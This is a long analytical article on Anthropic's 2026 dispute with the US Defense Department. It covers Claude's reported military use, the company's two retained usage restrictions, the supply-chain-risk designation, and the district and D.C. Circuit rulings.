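Much less is known about what Claude did in the war. A George Washington University tip sheet reports that two unnamed sources confirmed its use and that Claude helped the military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The figure doesn't show how many of those targets Claude helped choose. "Target identification" is also vague, since it could mean summarizing reports about a building or proposing the building for attack. By March 5 the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using the model.

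The reported uses are at least plausible, because the day before the ban Anthropic had listed intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among the department's uses of Claude. The tip sheet also mentions the earlier raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities and Amnesty International put the death toll at 168. An Iranian attorney prosecuting the case put it at 156, including 120 students, both boys and girls, according to The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*.

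There is no public evidence that Claude played a part in this strike. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites New York Times reporting that outdated targeting data may have led US forces to hit the school by mistake. According to other Times reporting mentioned on the radio program Science Friday, US officials thought it unlikely that AI was to blame. These early accounts came from officials of the government whose forces were under suspicion, so they don't settle the matter, but there is even less evidence for the speculation that Claude was involved.

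In a Bloomberg interview published in June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used." He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen," but said this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

Amodei's ignorance is unsurprising given the court's findings, since Anthropic has no records to consult. His assurance about the policy is harder to rely on. The policy prohibits lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, so he could correctly say that it permits helping a person choose targets. That doesn't establish whether someone in the military checked a particular target carefully or approved a list in a hurry. The department may be able to find out whether Claude was involved if it kept its prompts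 and risk scores from that day, but Anthropic cannot.

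## Anthropic's refusal to drop two usage restrictions

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department began talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. As far as Anthropic knew, the department had no objection to the usage policy it was already working under. Now it told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses," according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the lawsuit states that the demand covered all versions of Claude. The new terms would therefore have applied to classified networks too.

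Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human oversight. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Michael, who negotiated for the department, traded emails and draft clauses about these two restrictions. The government later filed the emails in court, so this exchange is unusually well documented. The evidence about the meetings is weaker because it comes from sworn statements each side prepared for the lawsuits.

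### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Language models make mistakes that their developers do not foresee, and in combat such a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. Anthropic objected to the technology as it stood, so a much better model would have weakened the objection.

The department could have answered that it would test Claude and decide for itself. A warning from Anthropic would have given officials the same information as a prohibition while leaving the choice to them. Amodei addressed this in a January 15 email, writing that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that the company was not second-guessing the military's conduct of operations. Anthropic's understanding of its models is a good reason for the department to consider its advice, but a weaker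 reason to let it make the final decision.

Anthropic also based the surveillance restriction partly on reliability. It feared that Claude, when told to look for one thing, would gather far more about Americans than the user intended and break privacy laws by accident. Amodei also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address." An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that it lacks the staff to read. A model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person, and a law written with human readers in mind might not forbid it. An "all lawful uses" clause would let the department use Claude for anything such a gap left legal.

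This seems to me a stronger argument than the one about weapons, because testing by the department cannot fix a gap in the law. Its unavoidable drawback is that when a company prohibits by contract something Congress has not prohibited, it limits the government in a way no elected body has voted for.

Anthropic's third reason concerned the company more than the model. Its founders set it up to develop AI safely, and it thought that removing the two limits would "undercut Anthropic's core identity." It also thought the limits hardly hindered the military in practice. Anthropic told the appeals court that Amodei knew of no case in which they had obstructed an operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

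### The department's reasons

The department argued mainly about authority, saying it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Hegseth later put this in constitutional terms, saying that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives," decide what the armed forces do. In early February Michael complained to the press that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things."

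On this view, the law already sets the limits, and a supplier should not add more. In one of the emails, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases." Hegseth also said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

Outside the government, Thayer (2026) made a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful uses, because commanders can't be sure how they will be able to use the product.

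The argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI is strong but incomplete. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If every supplier set its own limits on military use, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for each task. But the department's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, so its claim that the law already limits it is less reassuring to outsiders than it seems. A company that declines to sell its product for one purpose also isn't commanding anyone, particularly when the customer says it has many other vendors.

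### Who would have to call whom

The department's most specific fear was that Anthropic could exercise a veto during an operation. It traced this fear to the December 4 meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. In a later memo, Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain."

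Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role and says it proposed contract language that expressly disavowed one. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond the usage policy, and it read the remark about a call as an offer to make exceptions.

The two accounts may well describe the same conversation. Anthropic could have meant to be flexible by letting the department ask for a waiver if an emergency made one of the restrictions unreasonable. But an officer imagining a missile attack would take the same offer to mean waiting for a software executive to answer the phone. Michael had reason to dislike that arrangement, and Anthropic should have seen why. A waiver agreed in advance for defined emergencies would have been easier to defend.

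Still, "veto" overstates the power Anthropic would have had. Since the company could not switch Claude off, an officer who got no answer could have used the model anyway. The department would then have breached its contract and might have been sued, but the operation would not have stopped.

### The memorandum of January 9

During the email exchange, Hegseth made the demand on Anthropic a rule for every AI supplier. His memorandum of January 9, issued as the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, directs officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." It is also the source of the "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts, as it gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to add that standard language to any department contract for AI services.

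Other parts of the memorandum bear on whether Anthropic could safely leave reliability to the department. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how closely a model's behavior follows what people intend. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers," and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement Congress had not written into law. Under these instructions, the department may still test its models carefully, but its staff will be under pressure to finish quickly.

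One of the memorandum's seven priority projects, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth did not specify whether a person would approve each strike, so it is unclear whether the project would have conflicted with Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare. He also wanted GenAI.mil to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. Anthropic was therefore negotiating over a much larger deployment than its old terms had covered.

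### The argument becomes public

In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, including in surveillance and autonomous weapons. He discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Meanwhile, news stories used unnamed sources to report both sides' positions, and quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." In their emails, both Amodei and Michael complained about the "noise." Michael later blamed the publicity on Anthropic alone, which is hard to reconcile with the department's own comments to the press.

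By then the department also objected to the Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor about a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, although the court does not name it. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use. If so, the executive had no contractual ground for objecting. The incident was small, but Michael was already worried about a supplier interfering in operations.

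### Two opposite threats

On February 24 Amodei went to Washington to meet Hegseth. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended and later described the meeting under oath, and the government did not dispute what she said. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he would love to work with the company. He did not suggest that its models were insecure.

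Hegseth ended by warning that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

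The two threats implied contradictory views of Anthropic. Officials who suspected a company of planning sabotage would not force it to keep supplying secret military systems, and the court later treated the second threat as evidence that officials did not really believe the suspicion behind the first. As bargaining tactics, however, the threats were consistent, because each gave Anthropic a reason to sign. It would lose customers if it were excluded, and it would lose the restrictions anyway if it were compelled to supply the military.

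Compelling Anthropic would have been closer to partial nationalization than excluding it, because the government would have overruled the company's decision about what it was willing to sell. Hegseth did not use compulsion, perhaps because the legal case was untested and he had other suppliers. Customers often exclude suppliers, but not on the scale Hegseth intended.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values," and that current models could not safely handle some uses.

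### The directives of February 27

President Trump posted his order to federal agencies on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

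At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer conceded that this last order had "absolutely no legal effect at all." When the judge asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." The department still refused to agree to a court order blocking it. By then law firms had been telling clients to check how much they relied on Anthropic, so the announcement was already having practical effects.

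OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic on March 3, relying on two separate statutes. Courts have since upheld his use of one and rejected his use of the other. The designation is for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or secretly tamper with government systems, and no administration had applied it to an American company before.

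Michael set out the reasons for the decision only afterward, in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth's post. He wrote that the risk had grown during the talks from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. He said it rose first when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then when, in his telling, it asked for an approval role, then when it used the talks for publicity and became hostile in the press, and finally when its executive questioned how the military was using Claude. All of these steps were things Anthropic had said or asked for. Michael also made technical claims about hidden access to the model, which the government later stopped defending.

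### "Very close"

The talks continued after Hegseth signed the supply chain risk designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he hoped the new language would work because he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received the letters notifying it of the designation.

Michael's willingness to negotiate with Anthropic was consistent with only part of his memo. In it, he claimed that the restrictions created a risk by giving Anthropic an "operational veto." A better contract would have solved that problem, so he had good reason to keep negotiating. But he also called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might secretly alter its models, and no contract clause would make such a company safe. The government later weakened its position further by telling the court that the risk of tampering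 existed whatever the department's contractual rights were. If so, Michael should not have been close to a deal with Anthropic on any terms.

The government argued that the continued talks showed it was not punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The court concluded instead that the department would probably have made a quiet deal after making a public example of the company. Either way, the email is good evidence that the man who wrote the risk assessment did not think the United States had to cut ties with Anthropic immediately.

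No deal followed. Also on March 4, The Information published a memo in which Amodei had told his staff that much of what OpenAI and the department were saying was "straight up lies." The leak probably did not help, but it came too late to explain the designation. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and extended the ban to defense contracts. The department also canceled Anthropic's prototype agreement. Anthropic sued on March 9.

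### The cut-offs across civilian agencies

Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. On February 27 the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for offering AI to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the big mortgage companies, announced that it was ending all use of Claude. State Department officials passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP," "per POTUS." The Department of Health and Human Services told employees that it would disable Claude, and on the following Monday asked them to identify what depended on it.

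On Saturday, February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday that his department was withdrawing, and its staff had lost access to Anthropic's models by the end of that week. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Veterans Affairs, NASA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department also cut off some or all access around this time, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

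Very little of this concerned the dispute. Homeland Security might want to use Claude for surveillance, but a mortgage regulator has no use for autonomous weapons. The agencies also acted without the usual paperwork. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal update from that spring, reported that the government had issued neither a formal exclusion order nor government-wide instructions for carrying out the president's post.

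The effects spread to private customers. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if all of them stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but a judge suspended them on March 26 before anyone could check that estimate. Even a fraction of that amount would far exceed the roughly $2 million the department had initially committed under the prototype agreement.

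That difference explains much of the government's leverage. An ordinary customer who disliked the two restrictions could have ended the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The government could also threaten Anthropic's business with other agencies, defense contractors and companies that wanted to avoid trouble.

### What the restrictions could and could not do

The two restrictions had been in place since 2024, including when the department cleared Anthropic for classified work. According to the court, the department had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026. Neither the restrictions nor the model had become more dangerous in the meantime. The department began describing the restrictions as a risk after Anthropic refused its request to remove them.

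In fairness to the department, its plans had changed. A restriction that is tolerable in a limited deployment through partners may be much less tolerable in a tool for three million people, and a military that expects to depend on a model has more reason to worry about its supplier's rules. That would justify asking for new terms or buying from someone else, but it does not make a restriction the department had known about all along evidence of sabotage.

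It matters to other labs whether Anthropic was punished for keeping the restrictions or for defending them in public. The district court thought that public criticism drove the punishment, and the language of the two posts supports this. But the appeals judges' April 8 order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), gave Anthropic's refusal as the impetus. Hegseth's ultimatum fits their version better, since he asked Anthropic to sign, not to stop criticizing. I suspect that the refusal brought on the threat and the publicity made officials want to carry it out so harshly. A lab that refused quietly might have lost only its contract, but no lab can count on that.

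The contract did at least prevent the department from removing the restrictions on its own, and Anthropic never agreed to drop them. Because the department had to ask, the disagreement also became public. It might have stayed private if officials had been able to switch off a filter on their own network.

A contract with Anthropic restricts only what the military does with Claude. Hegseth had other vendors, and his January memorandum told officials to get "any lawful use" terms from all of them. Once the department has replaced Claude with models on those terms, only the law and its own policies will limit the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. The court's account of the talks does not mention any planned operation that the restrictions would have blocked, so the refusal may not have prevented any specific operation.

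The dispute has probably made it harder for other suppliers to ask for such restrictions. Trade associations told the district court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, one of those associations, argues that the September appeals ruling widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but its members are among the companies that must decide whether a usage restriction is worth the risk.

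## Two court rulings on the supply chain risk designation

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, 2026, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress sends disputes over one of them straight to an appeals court. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (D.C. Circuit) ruled 2–1 for the government. The judges largely agreed about how Claude works but disagreed about why the department had acted, and they applied different legal tests because the statutes differ.

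### What each statute covers

Congress passed the older law in 2010 out of concern that a global electronics industry had left military systems open to attack. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes it as a tailored power to protect the department's most sensitive systems. The law does not let the Defense Secretary exclude a company from other agencies' work or bar contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

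The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly than the older one. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls the 2018 act "rarely used."

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Secretary and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
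| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The list also includes sabotage and malicious functions, but adds "manipulate" |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none, though the Constitution may | Required, except for an urgent national-security interest |
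| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Before acting under the 2010 law, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Under the 2018 law, an agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend the exclusion and find a "significant" risk, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

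The D.C. Circuit therefore reviewed only Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law. Lin's case was wider, covering the designation under the 2010 law, President Trump's order to every agency, and Hegseth's post telling military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

### The interim orders

On March 26, Lin suspended all the measures before her while the case continued. Her order did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, which suggests it could accept the order for the time being.

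On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Together, the two orders left Claude barred from defense contracts but available to civilian agencies.

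National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected to some headlines' treatment of the April order as a win for Trump, noting that the judges had also granted the company's request for a fast decision. The objection was fair, since Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who sat on the April panel, later voted for Anthropic. But the May 19 argument went badly for the company. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth on supply risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

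### Judge Lin's ruling: retaliation

Lin decided the case without a trial because neither side disputed the facts that mattered. Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. To prove this, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect. As evidence of the motive, Lin relied on the two social media posts and on Michael's memo, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk.

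The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway. Its lawyers said the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the new terms in silence. But Lin pointed out that, in another filing, they had claimed Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. She reasoned that if this were true, signing the contract would not have prevented the punishment, so the refusal could not explain it.

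That argument exposes a contradiction in the government's case, but it fits poorly with the ultimatum of February 24, when Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic only if it did not sign. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. A contract term the department could not accept would explain why it stopped buying Claude, but not why a mortgage regulator stopped too or why Hegseth told contractors to drop Anthropic even for civilian work.

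The government also asked for the extra leeway that courts give it as an employer or a customer. Under that approach, a judge balances a contractor's right to speak against the agency's need to run its operations. Lin answered that the government had acted as a sovereign, because its measures went far beyond ending a contract. She wrote that it had made a public example of Anthropic to deter others, presumably AI companies and defense contractors. She added that Anthropic would also have won under the balancing approach.

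At the July 30 hearing, which Parloff live-blogged in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin quoted the exchange in her ruling to warn where the government's argument led.

### Judge Lin's other grounds

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the state takes something away. Damage to reputation normally triggers this right only when combined with the loss of a legal right. Lin relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's August 18 ruling on Hesai, a company the government had labeled a "Chinese military company." The label damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Anthropic had likewise lost the right to compete for government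 work, and it learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

The government needed an urgent reason to skip a prior hearing, and Lin found none. The department decides when to deploy a new Claude model, so it had time to ask questions first. Hegseth had also told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. A hearing might have helped the department too, since Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could alter Claude during an operation.

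Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, because the law is aimed at covert acts and hacks and Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms."

The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. He did not discuss alternatives in his six identical letters to congressional committees either. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, yet Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganization in 2025 had moved that job to his office. Even if it had, he was a poor choice to judge whether Anthropic was a security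 threat, because he was trying to win a contract dispute with the company.

Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary, meaning the government had not given a genuine, reasoned explanation for it. Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government also changed its explanation during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but in his March 24 statement he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

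Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, mainly because the company had barely argued it, and she ruled for some of the agencies on particular claims. She also left the department "free to select the AI vendor of its choice." Her ruling therefore gives a lab with usage restrictions no right to a defense contract, but it protects the lab from a much broader punishment for defending those restrictions in public.

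### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Rao joined. The AI news site Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law but was applying a different definition.

Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk exists if anyone could "manipulate" the way a product is designed or works and thereby "deny" its function. The majority thought Anthropic does this when it trains Claude, because training determines what the model will and won't do. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

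The majority also excused Hegseth from looking for a narrower measure. They wrote that he could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor. That choice is easier to defend for secret military systems than for a contractor's back office, but the majority did not require him to distinguish between the two.

Anthropic argued that the department had wrongly claimed urgency to avoid giving notice. The majority held that any such error was harmless. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the department's formal determination on March 19. It then responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority concluded that because Anthropic had made its case and lost, it could no longer show that an earlier chance would have helped. The majority also found no due process violation, because the need to move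 quickly allowed the department to act first and hear Anthropic afterward.

This is one of the weaker parts of the ruling. Hegseth had ended his February post with "This decision is final," so Anthropic was asking him to reverse a decision he had publicly staked his authority on, which is harder than persuading someone who has not yet committed himself. The D.C. Circuit had also been stricter a month earlier in the Hesai case, when it said it could not presume that an earlier opportunity to respond would have made no difference. The majority could distinguish the cases because Congress wrote an exception for urgency into the 2018 law, but using that exception would still require a real reason for urgency.

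The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected, but rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had focused instead on Anthropic's public criticism of the department's demand. Both findings could be true, since the refusal might explain the exclusion from defense work while anger at the publicity explains the wider attack. They are still in tension, because Michael complained about the press in the memo used for both designations.

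### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, thought the majority had misread "manipulate." The statute lists the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," which in her view limits it to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. For example, a rule against people who "forge, falsify or alter" records would not normally apply to a clerk who openly corrects a spelling mistake.

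She also considered what would happen to the company that replaced Anthropic. Under the majority's reading, she warned, it would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same national-security label. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has this backward, as its summary reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition.)

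The majority has a reasonable textual reply. The list already includes sabotage and malicious functions, so "manipulate" may add little if it also requires bad intent. Congress also wrote "any person" where the 2010 law uses "an adversary." But that change concerns who can pose a risk, and it still has an effect under Henderson's reading. The law would cover a bribed engineer at an American company, or a supplier that secretly collected its customers' data, even though neither is a foreign enemy.

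Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's statements point to different threats from the one the court found. Such statements help when a word is ambiguous, as the disputed word seems to be, but judges who put the text first may give them little weight.

### The next version of Claude

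The courts' technical disagreement is mostly about which model matters. Lin began with the model already running on the department's network. Anthropic can't alter that model or switch it off. For later versions, she relied on the department's power to test each one and reject it.

The majority looked further ahead, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A model protected from outside changes soon becomes outdated. To keep up, the department would have to accept new versions from Anthropic, which would decide how to train each one.

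If Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to plan a strike unless a person had approved the target, the department would probably discover this in testing and reject the model. That would prevent a surprise in combat, which was Michael's original fear. But the department would have to keep an aging model or find another supplier, and changing suppliers on classified networks takes months. The majority was right that testing doesn't remove this kind of dependence.

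However, the example has a weakness as a defense of the ruling. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms, and the government identified no attempt or plan by the company to enforce them through training. The majority had to predict what Anthropic might later build into Claude from its refusal to sign. That prediction could be correct, but it is about how the company would behave rather than an established fact about the technology.

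The same reasoning covers other labs. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable," but the government admits that other models are no safer in this respect. Every lab trains its models to do some things and refuse others. If doing so openly and for good reasons counts as manipulation, every lab could meet the majority's definition, and the agency would decide which to exclude.

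### Labs that openly keep safety limits

Publishing a limit gives a lab some protection under Lin's ruling, because a company that states its terms openly is not behaving like a saboteur. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, openness is no defense, and a published refusal policy might even help an agency make its case. This could reward labs for saying less about how they train models for the government, which would be bad for safety because outsiders already know very little about those models.

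The practical risk to other labs is smaller than the legal one. The department needs capable models and would have few left if it excluded every company whose model sometimes refuses requests. It also has to identify a "significant" risk and get its own officials to recommend the exclusion. A designation works best as a threat against a single supplier when others are ready to replace it, as they were when Anthropic refused.

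Trade associations told Lin that the measures had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray." Some of their members had built Claude's work into products they sold to the government and did not know what the rules now required. Four associations also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). Their support is more telling because some of their members compete with Anthropic and could have gained from its exclusion, although the associations had reason to be alarmed, since they represent companies that want government business on good terms.

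Employees of rival labs also filed briefs. Lin cited one in which 38 people at major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities.

Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, responded to Lin's ruling by arguing that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. He conceded that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review." His argument is a good reason for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms, and neither court questioned its right to do so. The argument is a weaker reason to designate the company a supply chain risk, because the department can normally solve the problem by buying something else.

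Subcontractors are the difficult case because if they build Claude into their products, the department may depend on it without having chosen it. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and cited one that restricts contracts with companies the government has suspended or barred. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and a standard subscription to Claude might well be one. The government therefore had a better argument about subcontractors than Lin allowed, although Michael never made it in his memo. The department could presumably have met the concern by forbidding Claude in particular defense contracts.

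Neither ruling lets the government override a lab's terms, and no court has ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions. The D.C. Circuit did let the department go beyond ending its own contract with Anthropic over those restrictions and also bar other companies from using Claude in their defense work. An ordinary customer could put the same ban in its own contracts, but could not back it with a formal finding that the supplier endangers national security.

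### Where the appeals stand

On March 2, before Hegseth signed the formal designation, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called it "political theater" that would "not stick." They were right about the measures Lin set aside, but the exclusion under the 2018 law has lasted. WIRED expected it to remain indefinitely during appeals in both cases, which may take years, as Bot Mutiny reported.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). The petition argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition also claims that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier decisions and Lin's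 judgment. The claimed conflict with Lin's judgment is strongest on speech and due process, since the majority accepted her reading of the 2010 law.

A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the unsettled meaning of "manipulate" also make rehearing plausible. If the court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme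 Court to hear the case.

The government's appeal of Lin's March order is before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause it until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal of her August judgment would go to the same court. A win for Anthropic there would not lift the exclusion under the 2018 law, because only the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court can overturn that exclusion.

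## OpenAI's classified contract and the dispute over refusals

OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that evening that the deal reflected the company's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force." The department seemed to have accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had just punished Anthropic for requesting.

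Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said on X that the Defense Department's contract refers to "certain existing legal authorities" and includes "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms," according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He added that xAI had accepted these terms and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. By his account, OpenAI's limits came mostly from existing law, while Anthropic wanted its own limits written into the contract.

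The deal amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, and both sides worked quickly. Altman called it "definitely rushed" and, according to the headline of Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026), "opportunistic and sloppy." The deal is separate from OpenAI's arrangement for unclassified work, which OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9. Fortune (2026) reported that the department added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil only at the end of August.

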